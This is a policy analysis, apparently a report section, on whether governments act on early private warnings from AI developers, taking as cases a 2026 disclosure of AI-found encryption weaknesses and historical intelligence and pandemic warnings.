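### Months of notice and years of migration

In this case, L in the lead-time test is the time between the companies' report and the public warning, and S is the time from the warning until somebody can use the weaknesses to do serious harm. Neither figure is public. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so the true lead time is unknown.

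Axios dates the talks to "summer". If they began between the start of June and the end of August, officials had about 13 to 26 weeks' notice before 2 December, or less if the companies found the weaknesses after the talks began.

The next table shows how long an attack must stay out of reach after 2 December for each group to finish in time. It uses the deadlines to estimate how long the work takes, and assumes that with notice the work would have started on the day the companies reported. The federal deadlines come from Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, and the table counts to the end of each deadline year. Otto, however, describes the June order as moving the whole federal deadline to 2030.

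| Work | Months needed with no notice | With 3 months' notice | With 6 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems, by June 2027 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Most important federal systems: key exchange, by 2030 | 49 | 46 | 43 |
| Most important federal systems: signatures, by 2031 | 61 | 58 | 55 |
| All federal systems, by 2035 | 109 | 106 | 103 |

Six months' notice removes most of the danger period for a technology company that can secure its systems in seven months, but only 12% of it for the most important federal systems. If a hostile government could use the weaknesses a year after the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic would be ready even without notice. Federal agencies would be about three years late without notice and two and a half years late with it.

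The federal deadlines may also be optimistic, judging by past migrations. In 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later some still had not, and the agency told them not to spend much on the move because they would soon have to change again. Choosing the next set of standards took until 2024.

Hurst gives a more discouraging example. The White House told federal agencies to adopt DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the system that turns website names into network addresses, by December 2009. Agencies already had guidance and a pilot project. Nearly 17 years later, NIST can still find federal domains without the signatures.

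Urgency could speed up the work this time, and much of it is under way. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. Signatures seem to be much further behind. Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of the security firm Artemis, told gHale that 95% of the certificates the company sees among its customers still use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum. Both figures can be true because a connection can use post-quantum key exchange with an RSA certificate.

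It's hard to estimate S. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, which fits an attack that is still very expensive. But two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could do the same. The companies noted that labs outside America are also doing research. A pause at the companies Washington favours would not stop a developer elsewhere, although it might prevent thieves from stealing a finished attack.

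### Traffic that somebody has already recorded

Upgrading protects future messages but not those already copied. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it years later, when a better attack or a quantum computer is available. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) was one of several general warnings about this danger, more than three years before the December advisory.

Suppose a ministry needs four years to replace its encryption and its messages must stay secret for ten. The attack must then remain impractical for 14 years to protect a message sent on the last day before the switch. Finishing six months sooner cuts that to 13.5 years and protects messages sent during those six months, but not earlier ones.

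Bellovin says the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. He isn't worried about somebody one day reading his old Amazon orders. This difference partly explains why the agency could tell its own customers to hurry while telling everyone else not to panic.

A forged signature is dangerous only while some computer still accepts the old key, so recording traffic today does not help a forger. But removing the danger requires every computer to stop trusting the old keys. Hurst warns that adding a new certificate authority isn't enough, because an attacker who can forge certificates under the old one can still fool any computer that trusts both.

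Confidential notice therefore put more traffic at risk, because in every month of secret talks, organisations that had not upgraded kept sending messages that an adversary could store. The government could have reduced this harm without revealing the discovery, since the June order and the older warnings already gave people a reason to adopt post-quantum key exchange. For example, it could have accepted the hybrid version earlier and cited the quantum threat as the reason.

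### Disagreement over which algorithms are weak

The NSA told operators to check for several algorithms that it does not approve for national security systems. Its examples included most elliptic curves, but not the larger P-384 and P-521. It did not list RSA, and it suggested P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for certain certificates during the transition.

On the day of the advisory, Valsorda inferred that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These include P-256 and Curve25519, which protect a large share of web traffic. He also thought the attack probably ran on ordinary computers, because the agencies had not reported a major advance in quantum computers.

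Hurst was less sure. The NSA was already recommending P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA in 2025, so he would have expected both in the advisory even if nobody had found a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, similarly notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure.

Some other evidence supports Valsorda's reading. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do. They may call a system broken if any attack on it is faster than the designers intended, even if the attack is impractical to run. But Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA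 and elliptic curves were affected.

Bellovin broadly agreed with Valsorda and took the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. This is a little overstated, because Google DeepMind had announced progress on factoring old 1024-bit keys only a month earlier. The approval is better evidence that longer RSA keys are still usable for now, though even that is uncertain, because the agency may have had to choose a stopgap from systems that people already run.

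Valsorda's reading is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether he is right. He and Hurst give nearly the same advice, which is to adopt hybrid key exchange first and then replace signatures. Their disagreement matters more to anyone who can't move to the new standards yet and has to choose between an old elliptic curve and RSA.

The secrecy also may not have hidden which algorithms are affected. Valsorda took only hours to identify a family of algorithms from public documents, and if he is right, a foreign intelligence service could have done the same. The agencies still protected the method, which is much more useful to an attacker. If he is wrong, the agencies' vague list has led engineers to rush to replace the wrong systems first.

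### Mixed messages and the cost of hurrying

On the same day, the NSA urged some organisations to "immediately accelerate" their transition, called the danger "a significant threat" and joined two other agencies in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. These statements can all be true because they were meant for different audiences, though the agencies did not explain this. The call to hurry was for owners and suppliers of classified and military systems, which may keep the same equipment for decades, and the reassurance was for the general public.

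Anthropic's lattice research had come out two days earlier, which added to the confusion. Otto's article linked the NSA warning to that research. Readers who believed this might have thought the new standards were the problem and delayed adopting them, the opposite of what the government wanted. The NCSC corrected the mistake on 3 December, and the two AI companies did on 5 December. One sentence in the original statement could have prevented the mistake without naming any affected algorithm.

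NIST, which sets the civilian standards, was slower to respond and said less. Late on 3 December, it said that it had assessed Anthropic's research and was confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to speed up (NIST, 2026). Soghoian complained that NIST named no algorithms, did not seem to address the private discoveries and did not link to the statement from its home page.

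On 21 October, NIST approved *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which sets out its approach. Under that plan, NIST would deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Forty-three days after approving the report, NIST promised a faster schedule. If Axios's dates are right, CAISI, which belongs to the same department as NIST, was already talking to the AI companies when NIST approved the report. NIST's standards team may not have heard about the findings, or may have published the old schedule to keep them secret.

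Prince first wrote on social media, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He then softened this to advice to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisory. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

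Cryptocurrency owners had particular reason to worry, because many coins rely on elliptic-curve signatures and no bank can reverse a theft. The Wall Street Journal reported fears of a "Bitcoin doomsday". Within hours of the warning, four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure addresses, according to a CoinDesk report quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The timing suggests a response to the warning, but the owners haven't explained the transfers, and four wallets are a very small part of the market.

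Soghoian expects rushing to cause the most harm. He compares the work ahead to the repairs before the year 2000, when organisations fixed software that could not handle the new date, but without the years of planning and testing. Hasty changes can take important systems offline. Some devices also have cryptography built into their hardware, so owners will have to replace them. Months of private notice could have reduced the harm if officials had used the time to test upgrades with hospitals, banks and power companies. The agencies haven't described any such work before 2 December, although they now promise to do more with these industries.

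### What Britain and other allies knew

Britain heard about the discovery through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that it was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies and told people not to worry about their bank accounts.

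Whitehouse did not say when Britain was told, so the British lead time is also unknown. Britain received the information from an intelligence partner, not through the early model access that the White House had tried to delay in September. Britain could therefore learn about a discovery without being able to test the model behind it.

The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that after the discovery, nobody should believe the deadlines were optional. The British knew that the discovery was real, so keeping the date is mild evidence that they did not expect widespread attacks soon. They may also have seen no realistic way to go faster.

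It's unclear whether other allies had any notice. Officials elsewhere who had no classified channel had only the public advisory, and had to choose between Valsorda's reading and Hurst's.

Reporting the weaknesses to the NSA raises a further problem, because the agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and might want to use the weaknesses itself. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them and kept quiet. He has no evidence that it did, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could say. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

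In this case the agency did warn the public, apparently sooner than the companies expected. Officials had a reason not to wait too long, because the companies could have gone public themselves. The NSA would not have faced that pressure over a weakness that only it had discovered.

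## Would earlier warnings have been acted on?

The NSA acted on what OpenAI and Anthropic told it about encryption, but the members of Congress who heard about GPT-4 at least six weeks before its launch apparently did nothing. Researchers have studied why governments act on some warnings and not others for more than 60 years, mostly by asking why surprise attacks succeed against countries that had plenty of warning. Their answers help in judging whether a letter from OpenAI in 2022 would have led to action.

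### Why warned governments are still surprised

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of missed warnings. American codebreakers could read secret Japanese messages before Japan attacked the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. Wohlstetter found that officials couldn't pick out the "signals", such as decoded cables and ship movements, from the "noise" of wrong or conflicting reports arriving at the same time (Los Angeles Times, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*). The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the book's foreword that people often don't act until they are sure the occasion requires it, and by then it is usually too late (SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

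In 2022 the warnings available to an education ministry included Mike Sharples's posts about essay-writing tools, but the ministry would have had to pick them out from everything else people were saying about AI that year. A developer's letter about a finished model would have been easier to notice.

Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) argues that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and that a shortage of clear signals is rarely the main problem. His later book, *Surprise Attack*, draws the same conclusion from Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. Disbelief is hard to overcome because it is usually reasonable. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who dismissed predictions of war every year from 1903 to 1950 and reputedly said he had been wrong only twice.

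Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares intelligence failures with successes such as the Battle of Midway, where Admiral Chester Nimitz believed his codebreakers and ambushed the Japanese fleet six months after Pearl Harbor. Dahl concludes that preventing an attack requires precise information about the particular plan and a decision-maker willing to listen.

Meyer, De Franco and Otto are less critical of officials. Christoph Meyer wondered whether ignored warnings had been as good as people later claimed, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). He and his coauthors studied warnings about foreign conflicts as attempts at persuasion. In their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), they argue that earlier researchers overestimated how many warnings there were and how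 persuasive they were. Many were heavily hedged or buried in routine reports.

They found that six things mattered most:

- how hard the case was to diagnose
- how much was politically at stake
- the skill and credibility of the people warning from inside government
- whether a few respected outsiders took up the case
- what else was competing for attention
- officials' existing policy preferences

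OpenAI's 2019 forecast about language models looks like one of these weak warnings. Its point about easier tools was one of many in a long report on how to release models, and it gave no date.

Advance notice of a model should help a lot if Wohlstetter is right, because it tells officials which report matters, but much less if Betts is right, because they may not believe it. Dahl's work suggests that notice helps when officials are receptive, and work by Meyer and colleagues suggests that its effect also depends on who sends it and how they word it.

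### Focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up an issue at one time and not another. He described three mostly separate streams: the problems people have noticed, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. New policy becomes possible when the three come together, usually for a short time. A sudden, visible event that moves an issue onto the political agenda, called a focusing event, can bring them together, but Kingdon thought it rarely did so by itself. It usually had to confirm an existing worry or be one of several similar events.

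Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden and uncommon, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. One of his cases is the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing about oil spill liability since the 1970s before it passed a law 17 months after the accident.

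ChatGPT fits this definition fairly well, although it was a product launch and its possible harms were spread across many groups. The EU already had draft provisions on general-purpose AI, and negotiators expanded them. Education ministries had no proposal ready, and England's took four months to publish even short advice.

Press coverage is a better guide to what governments will discuss than to how much harm is occurring. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws a similar lesson from OECD research on media reports of AI incidents.

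### Four separate failures over COVID-19

Governments had general warnings about pandemics for years before COVID-19. In January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence testified that the country remained vulnerable to a large outbreak. But Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, notes that the testimony also covered cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. It gave leaders little help in deciding what to do first. Once the virus appeared, different governments and organisations failed for different reasons.

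In the first weeks, governments lacked information. Chinese bureaucracy and fear of upsetting Beijing delayed reports of the disease, and many countries could test few people. The virus was probably spreading in the United States by late January or early February 2020, at levels too low for existing monitoring to detect. On 23 January, President Trump's briefer told him that it "did not appear that deadly". Dahl at first thought the intelligence agencies had done well at passing on what they knew, but he later wrote in Just Security that they had done little more than repeat public information.

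British officials had information but drew the wrong conclusion from it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes a 2018 risk assessment that scored the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of a new infectious disease at three. Planners therefore prepared for flu, but COVID-19 spreads without symptoms more often than flu does, and doctors had no antiviral drugs ready to adapt for it. Boris Johnson, prime minister when the pandemic began, later acknowledged that he "should have twigged" sooner.

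The World Health Organization had no authority to force countries to look for outbreaks or report them. In the United States, state and local governments make many of the most important public health decisions. The congressional intelligence committees received a classified briefing in February, but their members had no authority to close schools or open testing centres.

Britain also lacked capacity, and officials had known this for years. After exercises in 2016, a government report found that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Perfect information in January 2020 would have come too late to fix the shortfall. Ikani cites research on the "diminishing returns" of warning, which set in once too little time remains to mobilise a defence.

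A leader can also have all four and still not act. Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu, but took no decisive action. He later said he had been trying to keep a positive face. Pillar (2020), in *Former CIA Officer*, adds that even well-informed leaders sometimes face excruciating trade-offs that warnings cannot remove.

All four failures have occurred with AI. Nearly every government lacked information about GPT-4, and hardly anyone believed that ChatGPT would be popular. The White House has no authority to make privately funded laboratories buy screened DNA, and CISA, which Anthropic had briefed on Mythos Preview, was short of staff. The lack of information is the easiest of the four to fix, because a developer knows its own model and can tell a government about it, whereas a new virus has to be detected. But fixing it does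 not give a government more authority or capacity.

### The case that notice in 2022 would have changed little

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Officials act on visible events.
2. Private notice is not visible.
3. Private notice in 2022 would therefore have changed little.

The table lists the main cases in which a government heard something before the public did, and one general warning about biology.

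| Episode | Type of notice | Recipient | Lead time | First action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Iceland | Notice and access | Ministers, language volunteers | At least some weeks | Volunteers train the model | Better Icelandic, still with mistakes |
| GPT-4 in Congress | Preview | Members at a breakfast | At least 6 weeks | None recorded | None recorded |
| AI and biology, 2023 | General warning | Senators, US officials | 2–3 years | Executive order after 97 days | Full DNA-screening rules due in October 2027 |
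| Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Access | US and British testing institutes | Not public | Tests | No known change in policy |
| AI-designed toxins, 2025 | A specific weakness | US government, makers of screening software | Not public | Software repairs | Much of the problem fixed before publication |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Briefings | Senior US officials | Probably 3–4 weeks | Call with seven company heads | Warning to banks on launch day |
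| Fable 5, 2026 | Launch date and access | US officials and testers | Weeks | Tests | Forced withdrawal three days after launch |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Notice before launch | White House offices | Not public | Request for a limited release | Selected partners get it first |
| Encryption, 2026 | Specific weaknesses | US government | Perhaps 3–6 months | Reported request to pause the work | Public advisory |

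The record mostly supports the claim that officials act on visible events. Australian officials cited media coverage in their first urgent brief on ChatGPT, and Italy's regulator acted after press reports of a data leak. DeepSeek's paper on V3 had been public for a month when a fall in share prices made American politicians pay attention. But EU governments had agreed on provisions for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, and the NSA published its advisory without waiting for an attack.

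Private notice is less visible than a launch, and it can't count as a focusing event under Birkland's definition because the public doesn't hear about it. But officials can create a visible event of their own, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did when he summoned the heads of large banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A government that had promised confidentiality would usually have to wait until launch to do this, and would lose much of its lead time.

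A government may not need public attention to act, though the sceptic assumes it does. A parliament usually needs it, because hundreds of members have to agree that a problem deserves their time, but an agency that already has the necessary powers may need only a convinced director. Italy's Garante blocked Replika before it acted against ChatGPT, and neither order required a new law.

The sceptic's conclusion is still right for ChatGPT, but mainly because OpenAI didn't expect much interest in it. GPT-4 is a better test because OpenAI could have described a large advance in capability. Even then, an earlier warning would probably have led only to somewhat firmer EU drafting and earlier advice to schools.

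### The case that specific notice works

An optimist could reply that governments act when they get specific notice, have a measure ready and know which agency is responsible. The toxin case fits this best, because the people who heard about the weakness could repair the screening software themselves. The NSA could recommend replacement encryption standards because NIST had published them two years earlier.

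A case from outside AI shows how a warning can stall when nobody is responsible for handling it. Ikani recounts how Dutch intelligence broke into a Russian hacking group's network and told the NSA in 2015 that the group was inside the Democratic National Committee's computers. The NSA told the FBI, and that September an FBI agent phoned the committee's switchboard, hoping to brief its cybersecurity team. The committee had none, so the operator transferred him to the help desk. An employee who later took his call doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not fully cooperate until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of its emails the next month.

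The warning was specific, correct and early enough to act on. A letter about GPT-4 addressed to "the education ministry" could easily have ended up at a help desk too.

Leaving out the general warning about biology, the table has eight cases. In five of them, somebody did more than test the model before launch or disclosure. In two others, the testers had found little that called for action. Only the breakfast in Congress looks like a notice that officials received and ignored. This record probably makes governments look more responsive than they are, because newspapers write about notices that lead to public advisories, and ignored letters may never become public. Studies of surprise attacks have the opposite bias, towards ignored warnings.

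The optimist's cases may also depend on attention that earlier public shocks created. Of these cases, only Iceland's contact with OpenAI began before ChatGPT, and Iceland had asked for help. In those years Jack Clark was giving tutorials to a few congressional aides at a time. ChatGPT also led governments to set up offices that could receive a notice, such as UK AISI and CAISI. In autumn 2022, a developer with a worrying general-purpose model would have had no obvious official to notify.

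Agencies with long-standing responsibilities depended less on the publicity. The NSA was already advising organisations on encryption in 2005, and it would probably have taken a flaw in a widely used algorithm seriously in any year. Biology is harder to judge because, although the US government has acted on DNA screening much more often since 2022, the pandemic could explain the increase just as well as ChatGPT could.

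The view that governments would act on earlier warnings is therefore right about 2026, but that is weak evidence that it holds for 2022. A privacy regulator might have used a specific notice even then, because it had a legal duty and a form it could request. A government with no AI testing office would first have had to decide who should handle the warning.

### The costs of warning more often

The reception of GPT-2 shows how a warning can backfire. When OpenAI held back the larger versions in 2019, some AI researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. When it released the full model, the company reported no strong evidence of misuse. The warning about GPT-2 looked like a false alarm, although the accompanying forecast about easier tools later proved fairly accurate. It's unclear whether the episode made any official less willing to listen to warnings in 2022.

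In other fields, false alarms have made people less likely to believe later warnings. Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. According to a note in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the May alarm damaged the credibility of Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, so badly that he couldn't persuade his colleagues when he was right. Ikani describes a similar effect before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. France and Germany doubted the American warnings, partly because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

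One answer is to match the response to the strength of the warning. A precaution is worth taking if

**p × B > C**

where p is the chance that the warning is right, B is the damage the precaution would prevent, and C is its cost. Suppose an examination authority can send out guidance for £50,000 and prevent £1 million of damage. It should do so if the warning has more than a 5% chance of being right. Moving drafts into the classroom costs £3 million and prevents £10 million of damage, so the chance has to be above 30%. If several false alarms reduce the authority's trust in such warnings from 50% to 10%, it should still send the guidance but will drop the classroom drafts. These figures are invented, but they show why false alarms do most harm to expensive measures.

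Some mistakes are also harder to reverse than others. Barnett argues that governments may not know when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, because chips spread, training gets cheaper and societies come to depend on the technology. He recommends preserving that ability while doing so is still fairly easy. This is a good reason to tolerate some false alarms, but not to accept every precaution, however burdensome.

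Another drawback of early warnings is that they can leak. Traders as well as spies would want early word of a new model. Nvidia's shares fell so far after R1's release that a trader would have paid well for a week's notice of it. But as with Mythos Preview, most recipients need only a short description, which would be of little use to a hacker.

Too much secrecy is also harmful. In the Russian hacking case, American agencies wanted to keep their evidence classified. In July 2016, after they had traced the break-ins to Russia, the Director of National Intelligence was still saying publicly that the culprit was uncertain.

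Developers also gain from dramatic claims. A model that frightens officials sounds impressive to customers, and rules written in a hurry may suit the company that asked for them. But developers can gain from understatement too. In its 2022 white paper for EU officials, OpenAI played down the risks of GPT-3 and apparently left out GPT-4. An official who only discounts alarming statements will miss this kind of understatement.

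Independent checks help with both. Bommasani and colleagues call this "trust but verify" and recommend outside evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. UK AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview gave other governments an independent check. But testers have often had less time than such checks need.

More private notice could also mean more decisions made in secret. Dahl draws this warning from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American leaders gave intelligence agencies new powers to monitor their own citizens. The resulting surveillance programmes caused a scandal when they came to light, and investigators found they had contributed little to security. Officials who hear about an AI model early can ask its developer to delay it or limit which customers get it, and rivals or the public may never learn why.

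A government can reduce this danger by publishing its procedure in advance and each decision, with reasons, some months later. The White House has not published its testing framework. Xavier proposes setting "if-then" triggers beforehand, so that a certain capability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to tighter access or an independent review. That would leave officials less room to improvise or to favour a company.

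### When officials are likely to use a warning

The conditions below are an inference from nine AI episodes and a few older cases about war and disease. Most of the AI cases are American, and several rest on anonymous sources. With so few cases, it's impossible to say how much each condition matters on its own. Officials seem more likely to use a warning when:

- It concerns a particular model or weakness and explains what someone could do with it.
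- It reaches a named office with the power, staff and permission to respond.
- That office has a measure ready that costs little compared with the likely harm.
- Someone without a stake in the developer's success has checked the claim.
- The recipients may tell the people who have to carry out the measure.
- A recent event has made the danger easy to believe.

A recent event matters most to legislators, who need many colleagues to agree with them, and seems to matter least to an agency such as the NSA, which already considers the problem its job.

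Governments can arrange most of the other conditions before they receive any notice. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that they should, because AI systems that speed up AI research could compress years of progress into months. They also expect that much of the evidence would be available only inside the companies and that normal policymaking would be too slow. The group, which includes senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, wants companies to report standard measures of how far they have automated their research, and governments to prepare responses they can activate as the evidence comes in.

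In autumn 2022, a letter about ChatGPT would have met almost none of these conditions. A letter about GPT-4 to England's exam boards would have met more of them. It would have described a particular model to organisations with power over coursework that could have told schools to supervise more of it, as they did the following March. But nobody independent would have confirmed the claim, and the boards had not yet seen millions of people using a chatbot. They might have acted on the letter, but the chance was probably not much above one in two.
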